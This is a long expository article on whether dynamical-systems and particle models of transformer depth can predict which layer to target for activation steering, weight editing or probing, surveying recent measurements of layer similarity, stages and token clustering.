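# Can dynamical-systems theory of depth tell us where to intervene in a model?

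## What does it mean to treat a model's layers as steps in time?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that change them in turn. It then predicts the next token from the vectors that leave the last layer. Open models with seven or eight billion parameters typically have 28 or 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 has 80. Dynamical-systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time under a given rule. Because a transformer's vectors change from layer to layer, some researchers apply this theory to the stack by treating the layer number as time.

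This view is of practical interest because anyone who wants to inspect or change a model's internal state has to choose a layer, and intervening at the wrong one can be worse than not intervening. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model act more conscientiously by adding a vector at one layer at a time. The vector did almost nothing at early layers, helped at layer 15, and at some other layers left the model further from the target than no intervention did. The usual approach is to try every layer separately for each behaviour, which is how *Where to Steer* (2026) sets its fixed-layer baselines. This is much less practical for interventions that use several layers at once, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

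### What one layer does

The model keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update using two components, attention and a feedforward network, and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from across the sequence, with larger weights for tokens whose vectors match its own more closely. In a language model, the average includes only the token itself and earlier tokens. The feedforward network, which is two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, then processes each token separately. Rigollet (2026) points out in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* that tokens therefore interact only through attention. Normalisation rescales vectors to a standard size. GPT and Llama models normalise the input to each component but not the residual stream itself, which can therefore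 grow with depth.

Write $x_\ell$ for the vectors of all tokens after $\ell$ layers, and $f_\ell$ for everything that the next layer computes. Then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

Strictly, the feedforward network works on the stream after attention has changed it. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) writes out both parts and shows that the whole layer still has this form.

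### The Euler step

A differential equation $dx/dt = f(x,t)$ gives the speed of a moving point at every place and time. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer, treats the speed as constant for a short time $h$ and moves the point accordingly:

$$x(t+h) \approx x(t) + h\,f(x(t),t).$$

With $h=1$ this is the layer update. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) traces the observation to three 2017 papers on residual networks, an older design with the same additive structure. *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations* (2018) states it in this form, with the step size fixed at 1. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (2019) extends it to transformers, treating tokens as moving particles.

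Suppose a model's state is a single number $x$, and each layer adds $f(x) = -x/2$ to it. Starting from 8, three layers produce 4, 2 and 1, while the differential equation $dx/dt = -x/2$ reaches about 1.79 at time 3. Using more layers with smaller updates narrows the gap. Six layers with updates half as large end at 1.42, and thirty with updates a tenth as large end at 1.72. The remaining gap is the truncation error, which *IIET* (2025) calls significant for a method as simple as Euler's. Numerical analysis treats this as an error in the steps, because they are meant to approximate the equation. But a transformer actually runs the layers, so the gap is an error in the equation as a description of the model.

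When updates are large, the network and the differential equation can behave in completely different ways. If $f(x) = -3x$, a state that starts at 1 becomes −2, 4 and then −8 over three layers, while the solution of the differential equation shrinks smoothly towards zero. A theorem about the equation would then wrongly predict that the network's state settles, when it actually grows in magnitude at every layer.

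Any list of vectors can be written in Euler form, since each vector equals the one before plus the difference, so the form alone is not evidence of anything. It becomes informative only with further assumptions, mainly that updates are small and that neighbouring layers do similar things. Whether trained models meet these assumptions has to be measured. Farid adds that each layer has its own weights, so the rule of motion changes at every step. Farid also points out that the stack runs for only 6 to about 100 steps, so long-run concepts such as an attractor (a state that nearby states approach in the end) need finite-time replacements.

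### Steering, editing and monitoring

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, discusses three ways this research could help with safety: steering, knowledge editing and monitoring. All three require choosing a layer.

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applies one method to four models. It uses pairs of answers that differ in one behaviour, such as flattering the user. The average difference between the model's internal states for the two answers at layer $\ell$ gives a direction $v_\ell$. Steering then replaces the residual stream at that layer, $x_\ell$, with $x_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Raj also rescales the directions so that, at a given layer, the same $\alpha$ gives the same size of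 push for every behaviour.

Editing changes chosen weights in particular layers so that the model gives a different answer about a fact, such as which city a landmark is in. Monitoring reads the model's internal states, without changing the model, to detect what it represents or is about to do. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the states at one layer.

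A layer sweep repeats the same intervention or measurement at many or all layers and compares the results. The first round of Raj's sweep applies one push in each direction at every layer, which takes 64 settings per behaviour for a 32-layer model. The second round tests a range of strengths at each of the nine layers around the most responsive one. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 14 has a relative depth of 0.50 in a 28-layer model and 0.44 in a 32-layer one.

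The same direction can be used both to detect a behaviour and to steer it, but the best layer for each may differ. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, both as detectors and as steering vectors. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. A prediction of "the right layer for deception" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the layer is for detection or steering.

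### Forming, stabilising and collapsing

Theories of depth include claims about where representations form, stabilise or collapse. There is no single agreed way to measure any of these, and the choice of measurement can change the answer by dozens of layers.

A property may count as formed once a probe can read it, or once changing it changes what the model does. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) measured both in Llama 3.3 70B, which had to infer its conversation partner's level of expertise from four possibilities. Probe accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, against 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. For the causal test, they used pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise. They added the difference between the two internal states at one layer and measured how far this moved a readout at the last layer, from 0 (no effect)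 to 1 (the full difference). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

Some of that rise is guaranteed, because a patch at the readout layer swaps in the other dialogue's state and the curve therefore has to end at 1. The informative part is how late it climbs. The readout is also an imperfect measure, since it is a probe placed deep in the network, where expertise is hardly readable any more. A second check compared the final states directly, without a probe, and found an effect that rose from layer 8 and levelled off by layer 32. The study covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the exact layers are a poor guide to other cases, but there is a large gap between the layers where expertise is readable and those where patching it is effective.

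A probe can be accurate at a layer that contributed nothing to the property, because the residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore considers only layers where accuracy is close to its peak, and places the property's formation where the average probe score for positive examples rises most steeply.

Stabilising can mean that later layers change the representation little, or that they undo a disturbance. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) illustrates the first meaning. It computed a direction for the use of analogies at each layer and compared neighbouring layers. The direction turned quickly at first and then held steady. The best steering layers were near this transition, although the study chose its layers by a full sweep, not from this pattern. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, examined the second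 meaning by moving the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B away from its usual path. They report that the path corrected itself, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

The one-number example separates the two. If $f(x)=0$, no layer changes the state, so a push of size 1 is still there at the end. If $f(x)=-x/2$ and the state starts at zero, it also stays there, but three layers shrink the same push to an eighth. The undisturbed state is the same in both networks, yet steering would work in the first and fade in the second. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that something like the second case occurs in Llama 3.3 70B. Steering at layer 33 may leave the later layers more room to correct the push than steering at layer 50. This is a hypothesis, and layer 33 was chosen because the results there looked better.

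Collapse can mean any of three things. The token vectors within one input may become similar to one another, the vectors for different inputs may become similar, or the vectors may come to span fewer dimensions. Vectors can span few dimensions without being similar on average. If half the tokens point one way and half point the opposite way, their average similarity is about zero, but they span only one dimension.

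A common way to count dimensions in use starts from the share $p_i$ of the vectors' total squared length that falls along each independent direction, and computes the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The number $e^S$ is then a rough count of the directions. Two directions with equal shares give 2, and two directions with shares of 99% and 1% give about 1.06. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies this entropy to the tokens of one input (prompt entropy) and to the average vectors of many inputs (dataset entropy).

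The number of dimensions that representations occupy within one text and the number they occupy across many texts can move in opposite directions. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated the number for the tokens of a single text, using 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Shuffling the tokens raised it in the early and middle layers. In earlier work that compared only the last token across many texts, shuffling lowered it. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to tokens from one coherent text having related meanings, which last tokens from unrelated texts mostly do not. So a report that "the representation collapses in the middle layers" could mean that the tokens within a text occupy fewer dimensions, or that the last tokens of many texts do.

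### What a useful prediction would look like

Three kinds of theory apply to these events. Continuous-depth models replace the stack of layers with a differential equation and use theorems about its solutions. Interacting-particle models treat tokens as points that attract or repel one another through attention as depth grows, and they usually leave out the feedforward network. Local linear models use the Jacobians of a trained network, the matrices that describe how a small change at one layer affects a later state.

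These supply different kinds of evidence. A theorem about a differential equation or a particle system holds for a simplified model and may not carry over to Llama or GPT. A Jacobian is computed on the real network, but it describes only small changes around particular inputs. A sweep shows what an intervention of realistic size does, but not why. Farid notes that the theory of depth rests mostly on networks at the start of training and on models with simplified attention, which differ from the models people want to steer.

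To guide interventions, a theory would have to predict which layer to target before anyone tests the layers. Predicting a band of layers would be enough, and is probably more realistic. *DimSteer* (2026) tested six layers of Qwen3.5-4B for control of writing style and found that no single layer worked best for every prompt and style. Layers 18 to 24 gave usable results, and *DimSteer* chose layer 21 to represent this band.

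The prediction also has to beat rules that need no theory, and "use the middle" is a strong one. Skean and colleagues found that on 32 tasks, such as sorting and grouping texts, the best layer was often around mid-depth. For probes, other choices may do almost no better than this rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed every model at a relative depth of about 0.44 and then checked ten depths. In every case, the AUROC at the fixed depth was within 0.006 of the best. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

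The choice of layer matters more for steering, though less than a comparison with the unsteered model suggests. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much probability five models gave to answers that fit a target trait, averaged over six traits. In Llama-8B the figure was 77.6% without steering, 80.0% with a randomly chosen layer and 83.4% with the layer their method picked, so steering at a random layer achieved over two fifths of the gain. A more obvious method, choosing the layer where examples with and without the trait are easiest to tell apart, did worse than the random choice in three of the five models.

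## Do a language model's layers form a smooth flow?

The Euler form fits any stack of layers, so something more has to hold before a differential equation describes the stack well. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, work out what that is for residual networks of the form

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{N} f_n(x_n), \qquad n = 0, \dots, N-1,$$

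where $N$ is the number of layers. The total time is always 1, so adding layers makes each step shorter. They compare the network with a differential equation whose velocity at time $n/N$ is exactly $f_n$, and which moves smoothly from one layer's rule to the next in between. The gap between the two paths is at most

$$\frac{e^{K}-1}{2K}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N}.$$

Here $K$ limits how strongly the velocity changes with the state, and $C_N$ is the greatest acceleration in the region that the equation's path crosses. Acceleration arises because the velocity varies with the state and because the rule itself changes with depth. If each layer's rule differs from the next by a fixed amount, the equation's rule must change by that amount within a time of $1/N$. $C_N$ then grows in proportion to $N$ and cancels the $1/N$ in the bound, so adding layers does not tighten it.

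Two one-number examples from the paper show that the failure is real. In one, layer $n$ adds $n/N$. The last layers add almost 1 each however deep the network is, so the updates do not shrink, and the equation ends exactly 1/2 above the network whether $N$ is 10 or 10,000. In the other, every layer adds $1/N$, which takes a state from 0 to 1. But each layer computes its update by squaring a weight, and the weights alternate between 1 and −1. An equation that slides from each weight to the next passes through 0 between every two layers, where the velocity vanishes, and it ends at 1/3. (Interpolating the updates instead of the weights would match this network perfectly, so a network does not even have a unique differential equation.)

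A transformer has no built-in factor of $1/N$, so its layers form a smooth flow only if they learn updates that shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as models get deeper, and if neighbouring layers also become more similar. Sander and colleagues prove that training preserves this similarity in one case, a network whose layers are all linear and which starts with a small loss and similar weights in neighbouring layers. It does so because similar neighbours receive similar gradients. The proof does not cover language models, whose layers are nonlinear and normally start with independent random weights. Depth alone does not produce a smooth flow either. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer network to compute $-x^2/2$, and some of its paths crossed, which solutions of a differential equation cannot do.

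### Three accounts of depth

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) ask which of three accounts fits language models. Under composition, layers carry out distinct steps, each building on earlier ones. Under discretised flow, layers are small steps along a smooth path. Under averaging, many layers roughly approximate the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds their outputs.

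If composition dominated, a model should finish processing easy tokens in its early layers, and a deep model should repeat a shallow model's early layers and add new ones on top. Discretised flow and averaging both imply that a deeper model takes smaller steps throughout, but only discretised flow requires neighbouring updates to point in nearly the same direction, and to align more closely as depth increases.

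Liu and colleagues ran 4,800 web documents, about two million tokens, through Pythia, a family of open models that come in many sizes. They measured the angle between each token's residual stream vector before and after each layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the vector by close to 90 degrees. The layers between turned it much less, and by similar amounts. In the idealised path that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, these smaller turns were about 26 degrees (0.45 radians). This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% hardly moved in the middle layers, and the ones Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of their documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly proportional to one over the number of layers, while the first and last layers still turned the vector by large angles.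 Qwen-2.5 and OPT models behaved in broadly the same way, except that OPT's last layer did not turn the vector by a large angle.

Almost no tokens finished early, which counts against composition as the main use of the middle layers. The updates of neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues did not treat the weak correlation as decisive, because they did not know how large the angle between those updates would be in a smooth network.

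### What the loss adds

The three accounts also differ in how quickly depth should reduce the loss, the model's average prediction error. Liu and colleagues fitted

$$\text{loss} = E + k_1 m^{-p} + k_2\,\ell^{-q} + k_3 D^{-r}$$

to 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. Here $m$ is width, $\ell$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the fit sets the other letters. The depth exponent $q$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth cuts the depth part of the loss to a little under half. Leaving the first and last layers out of the count gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The formula is an assumption, although it fits with an average error of 0.4%. Deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, which makes the two contributions harder to separate.

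Averaging predicts an exponent of 1. The average of $\ell$ independent attempts has an error of about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives $1/\ell$. For a well-trained smooth flow, the loss should fall much faster, as $1/\ell^3$, because one Euler step makes an error of about $1/\ell^2$, and $\ell$ independent errors of that size add up to about $\ell^{-3/2}$, which is then squared.

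To check this reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention ("students", 6 to 48 layers deep) to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" of the same design. When every teacher layer had the same weights, the teacher's path was smooth, and the students' exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at convergence. When each teacher layer had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. These latter students also resembled language models internally. Each layer turned the vector by about the same amount, which was smaller in deeper students, and the updates from neighbouring layers were nearly at right angles to each other.

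An exponent of about 1 does not by itself show that layers are averaging. Students of a smooth teacher also gave about 1 when the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, because training was too slow to finish. Language models also learn from peaked distributions, since the next word is often nearly certain, and the argument for averaging assumes that unfinished training is not what limits them. The directions of the updates are therefore stronger evidence for averaging than the loss is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same exponent and similar hidden states.

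### Signs of order between layers

Other measurements show more regularity. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied more than 30 language models. They computed the Jacobian of each layer's update, excluding the residual stream that the layer carries forward. The top singular vectors of this matrix show which input changes the layer responds to most strongly and in which directions it writes the response. These directions lined up across layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. The alignment grew during the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, especially between neighbouring layers. Models with stronger alignment also had higher benchmark scores ($R^2 = 0.8$).

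Layers can have aligned Jacobians even when their updates are only weakly correlated. Suppose that layer $\ell$ adds $Ax + b_\ell$, with the same matrix $A$ in every layer but a different vector $b_\ell$. Every layer then responds to a small push in the same way. But if the vectors $b_\ell$ are large and unrelated, the updates point in unrelated directions, and the path is not a smooth flow. Steering depends on the response to a push, so the alignment, if the finding is reliable, would matter more for steering than the weak correlation. Farid reports that training made the directions that consecutive layers stretch less aligned, which seems to conflict with that finding. But the two analyses may not measure the same thing, since Aubry and colleagues removed the carried-forward part.

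Aubry and colleagues also report that training makes tokens' paths straighter. Their line-shape score rescales each update to a vector $u_\ell$ of length 1 and divides the number of layers by the distance that these unit steps cover together:

$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{L}{\left\| u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L \right\|}.$$

A straight path scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25 and randomly initialised ones 6.54, so training straightens the paths but leaves them far from straight. For comparison, 32 unit steps at right angles to each other would end $\sqrt{32}$ from the start and score about 5.7. If a 32-layer model took unit steps and scored 4.25, the average cosine between pairs of updates would be about 0.025, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. That fits the weak correlations in Pythia better than a nearly straight flow.

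The residual stream can also look smooth because each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it. Fernando and Guitchounts found strong continuity from layer to layer in individual coordinates of the stream, along a path that curved and accelerated, but this accumulation guarantees some continuity. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculate how much in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. Their similarity measure compares how two layers arrange the same set of passages relative to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every layer added an equally large update unrelated to the others, the states after layers $i$ and $j$ (with $i<j$) would still have a similarity of $i/j$, which is 0.5 for layers 16 and 32 and 0.97 for layers 31 and 32. Similar states therefore do not show that the layers between them compute similar things.

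In 15 of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested, states were more alike across depth than this reference allows, and correlated updates explained most of the excess. This result and the near-right angles in Pythia can both hold, because the similarity measure ignores rotations. Two layers can write at right angles and still sort the passages in the same way, for instance by topic. The finding is consistent with layers doing overlapping work, but it doesn't establish whether they form a flow.

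### Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

A more direct test of whether layers are interchangeable is to remove or rearrange them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected a transformer's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

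Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations can run in either order. But small updates would produce much the same result whatever the layers do. If one layer multiplies a number by 1.1 and another adds 0.1, then starting from 1 the two orders give 1.20 and 1.21, whereas deleting either layer gives 1.10. Swapping neighbours is therefore a weak test, which both discretised flow and averaging pass.

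Larger rearrangements are more informative, because a flow has to go through its steps in order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel. Performance on some classes of problems held up under all three changes, and the middle layers were surprisingly uniform, unlike the first and last ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that every earlier study of this kind found that such changes hurt performance more on maths problems, as one would expect if some layers build on the results of others when solving them.

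Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder maths problems, and questions that chain together more facts, shift computation to later layers, and mostly found that they do not. They also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. If the larger model repeated the smaller one's computation and then continued, the maps would have worked best between layers with the same number. So the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, which supports using relative depth to transfer a layer choice between models.

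### Stages

Layers seem to be interchangeable only within regions of the stack. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The earliest layers combine tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction. From about halfway, layers turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages can overlap.

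The halfway change is the best supported of these. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle layers. At the same point, updates went from mostly opposing what was already in the stream to reinforcing it. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' updates much less than skipping one in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer also had very little effect on the processing of later tokens, although it still affected the model's prediction of the next token. Most of these tests used only ten maths problems, but other Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

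Liu and colleagues allow that the stack could consist of a few groups of layers with different jobs and averaging inside each group, since their angles measure how far each layer moves the state, not what the layer does. Adding depth would then mostly enlarge the groups. They point to causal tracing of factual recall in Pythia-12B, which picked out two separate groups of layers.

### What this implies for choosing a layer

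None of these experiments steered a model, so the following is inference. If composition dominated, a push could easily come a layer too early, before the model had built what the push was meant to change, or a layer too late, after other layers had used it. The only safe approach would be to test every layer. If the flow were smooth, the effect of a push would change gradually with depth, and testing about every fourth layer would show where it peaks. If averaging dominated, the exact layer within the middle band should matter little, because neighboring layers do much the same thing.

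Even then, the effect of an intervention can vary across the band. A vector added after layer 10 of 32 passes through 22 more layers, and one added after layer 25 passes through 7. If each of those layers responds to the added vector, the total effect can differ a lot between the two places, even though no single layer is special. Editing the weights of one layer among many similar ones changes only a small part of their combined output, so if the layers work by averaging, spreading an edit over several of them should help.

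The change halfway through the layers suggests a limit on how late to steer. If later tokens depend little on what the second half of the layers computed for earlier tokens, adding a vector there should mainly affect the token being predicted. A vector meant to change how the model reads the rest of the text should therefore be added at an earlier layer. Skipping a layer disturbs the model differently than adding a vector does, so this prediction needs its own test.

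The exact choice of layer should matter most near a boundary between groups of layers. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) gives an example from tasks with three inputs, A, B and C. It splits the last token's state into parts that depend on pairs of inputs and a part that depends on all three. Between layers 15 and 17, removing the A–B part caused a sharp drop in performance, and keeping it preserved performance. From around layers 17–18, the same was true of the three-way part. An intervention aimed at the A–B part would probably work at layer 16 and could miss at layer 19, even though both would fall well within the middle layers on a coarser measurement.

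## What do particle models predict for tokens as depth grows?

Particle models describe how the tokens of a text move relative to one another, whereas the evidence in the last section mostly concerned the path of one token's vector through the stack. The models assume a smooth flow, which fits Pythia's layers poorly, and reduce each layer to a very simple form of attention. These simplifications make it possible to prove theorems about where tokens end up and how long they take to get there. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that most later papers start from.

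### Building the model

Each of the $n$ tokens in a text has a vector of $d$ numbers. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which places the tokens on a sphere of radius 1, so they differ only in direction. The inner product $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ of two normalised vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

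In a transformer, attention first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, the query, key and value matrices ($Q$, $K$ and $V$). The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on $\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle$, and what token $i$ receives in return is $Vx_j$. The particle model sets all three to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}}.$$

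The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. Suppose a token has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0 with two other tokens. With $\beta=1$, it gives 44% of its attention weight to itself, 40% to the first and 16% to the second. With $\beta=8$, the shares are 69%, 31% and 0.02%.

The weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ acts as a pull on token $i$. Part of this pull points along $x_i$ and would only change the vector's length, which normalisation would then undo. The projection $P_x y = y - \langle x,y\rangle x$ removes that part and keeps the part that turns the token. Treating each layer as a short time step gives the self-attention equation:

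$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,x_j\right).$$

The equation leaves out or changes a good deal:

| In a typical language model | In the particle model |
|---|---|
| Attention, then a feedforward network | Attention only |
| Many attention heads in each layer | One head |
| Learned query, key and value matrices | The identity matrix for all three |
| Different weights in every layer | The same weights in every layer |
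| Normalises the input to attention | Keeps the residual stream itself at length 1 |
| Tokens attend to themselves and earlier tokens | Tokens attend to all tokens |
| A fixed number of layers | Continuous time with no end |

Later papers relax several of these assumptions one at a time, but none of the theorems below includes the feedforward network, which Geshkovski and colleagues describe as critically important in applications. Papers usually justify weight sharing by citing ALBERT, a small language model that reuses one set of weights in all its layers. Weight sharing also removes one of the two causes of acceleration described in the last section, because the rule of motion no longer changes with depth.

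Whether tokens move together or apart depends most on the choice of $V$. Tokens attract one another when $V$ is the identity, and repel one another and spread out when it is minus the identity.

### Why everything ends in one cluster

If the vectors have at least three dimensions, then for any number of tokens, any $\beta \ge 0$ and almost any starting arrangement, all tokens converge to a single point. Rigollet traces this result to work on how coupled oscillators synchronise. The exceptions have zero probability if the tokens start at random. For example, two exactly opposite tokens stay still because the pull on each is along the line that joins them and the projection removes it, but the slightest displacement breaks this balance.

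The proof uses an energy, which up to a constant is

$$E = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}.$$

The energy is largest when all tokens coincide, and under the self-attention equation the tokens always move so that the energy rises. A classical theorem for smooth systems of this kind then shows that the tokens must approach a stationary arrangement. Many such arrangements exist, but in three or more dimensions every one except the single cluster has an escape direction, a small displacement that lets the energy rise further. Only exceptional starting points lead to an arrangement with an escape direction.

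This says nothing about speed. Geshkovski and colleagues prove an exponential rate when all tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction $u$ has a positive cosine with every token. Consider the token $x_i$ that is furthest from $u$. Its cosine with $u$ changes at the rate

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\big(\langle x_j,u\rangle - \langle x_i,x_j\rangle\langle x_i,u\rangle\big).$$

No term in this sum can be negative, because every other token is at least as close to $u$ as the outermost one and no cosine exceeds 1. The outermost token therefore never moves outwards, and the region that contains the tokens keeps shrinking until they coincide. Once they are close together, the pull on each is roughly proportional to its distance from the rest, so the distances shrink exponentially. This argument works for any query and key matrices as long as $V$ is the identity.

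Random tokens always share a hemisphere if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, this holds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens the probability is still one half. The theorem's weakness is its convergence rate, because the proof's bound on that rate becomes exponentially small as $\beta$ grows.

The model also implies that whether a steering intervention lasts depends on how many tokens receive it. Turning all tokens by the same amount turns their whole future path, so the push neither grows nor fades. But if we push a single token when the cluster is already tight, the others pull it back, and the cluster as a whole ends up moving by only about $1/n$ of the push.

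### When all pairs have the same angle

One special case reduces the whole system to a single number. If every pair of tokens has the same cosine $r$, symmetry keeps all the cosines equal. To find how fast $r$ grows, consider what moves token $i$ towards token $k$. The pull of $k$ itself contributes $1-r^2$, each of the other $n-2$ tokens contributes $r-r^2$, and token $i$ contributes nothing. These add up to $(1-r)(1+(n-1)r)$. Each contribution carries the weight $e^{\beta r}/(e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta r})$, and token $k$ moves towards token $i$ equally fast, so

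$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta r}(1-r)\big(1+(n-1)r\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta r}}.$$

Integrating this numerically from $r=0$, where all tokens are at right angles, gives the following times:

| Tokens | $\beta$ | Starting rate | Time to $r=0.1$ | to 0.5 | to 0.9 | to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.92 | 4.11 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.00066 | 53.6 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
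| 1,024 | 1 | 0.0020 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.00050 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 12.3 |

With 32 tokens and $\beta=8$, almost three quarters of the time passes before the cosine reaches 0.1. The rise from 0.5 to 0.99 takes only 2.7 time units, about the same as with $\beta=1$. Near the end, $1-r$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ for any $\beta$. So a larger $\beta$ mainly delays the collapse and hardly slows it once it starts. Someone who measured the average cosine during that delay would see almost no change and could easily conclude that the tokens were stable.

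The delay comes from tokens attending to themselves. A token gives itself more weight than it gives all the others together as long as

$$r < 1 - \frac{\ln(n-1)}{\beta}.$$

For $\beta=8$ the limit is 0.57 with 32 tokens but only 0.13 with 1,024, which is why the longer text collapses much sooner even though it starts more slowly. Neither text has such a phase for $\beta=1$. Rigollet concludes that attention has to become sharper as texts get longer, with $\beta$ growing in proportion to $\log n$. Otherwise it averages over all tokens and speeds up the collapse. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, scale attention this way.

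The equal-angle case is relevant to random tokens because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if $d$ is large enough, random tokens follow the equal-angle curve with a probability of at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$. This bound is useless in practice, because even for two tokens it is negative unless $d$ exceeds about $10^{57}$. In the simulations with 32 tokens, however, the time of collapse came closer to the equal-angle prediction as the dimension rose, and the two agreed well at 1,024 dimensions. But the tokens of a real text are not random, and some start much closer together than others.

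### Groups that last for a long time

When some tokens start close together, they can form several groups long before everything merges. This is the metastable state, and Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that it exists. They assume that the tokens start in separate groups. Every token has a cosine of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with the centre of its group, and tokens from different groups have a cosine of at most $\alpha$, even if the groups spread a little. If $\beta$ is large enough, the tokens of each group draw tightly together, and the groups then stay apart until at least

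$$T_2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

The exponential in the attention weights causes this. Once a group has drawn together, its tokens give nearly all their attention weight to one another, which no longer moves them. Only the pull of other groups still moves them, and it is weaker by a factor of about $e^{-\beta(1-\alpha)}$.

"Large enough" is a strong condition. For 32 tokens with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0$, the theorem applies only if $\beta$ is above about 13. The guaranteed time is about 380 units at $\beta=14$ and more than 150,000 at $\beta=20$. The effect also appears at values of $\beta$ too small for the theorem. No arrangement of five tokens meets the theorem's condition at $\beta=4$, but in one simulation at that value, five tokens on a circle formed two groups by about time 9 and kept them until about time 356.

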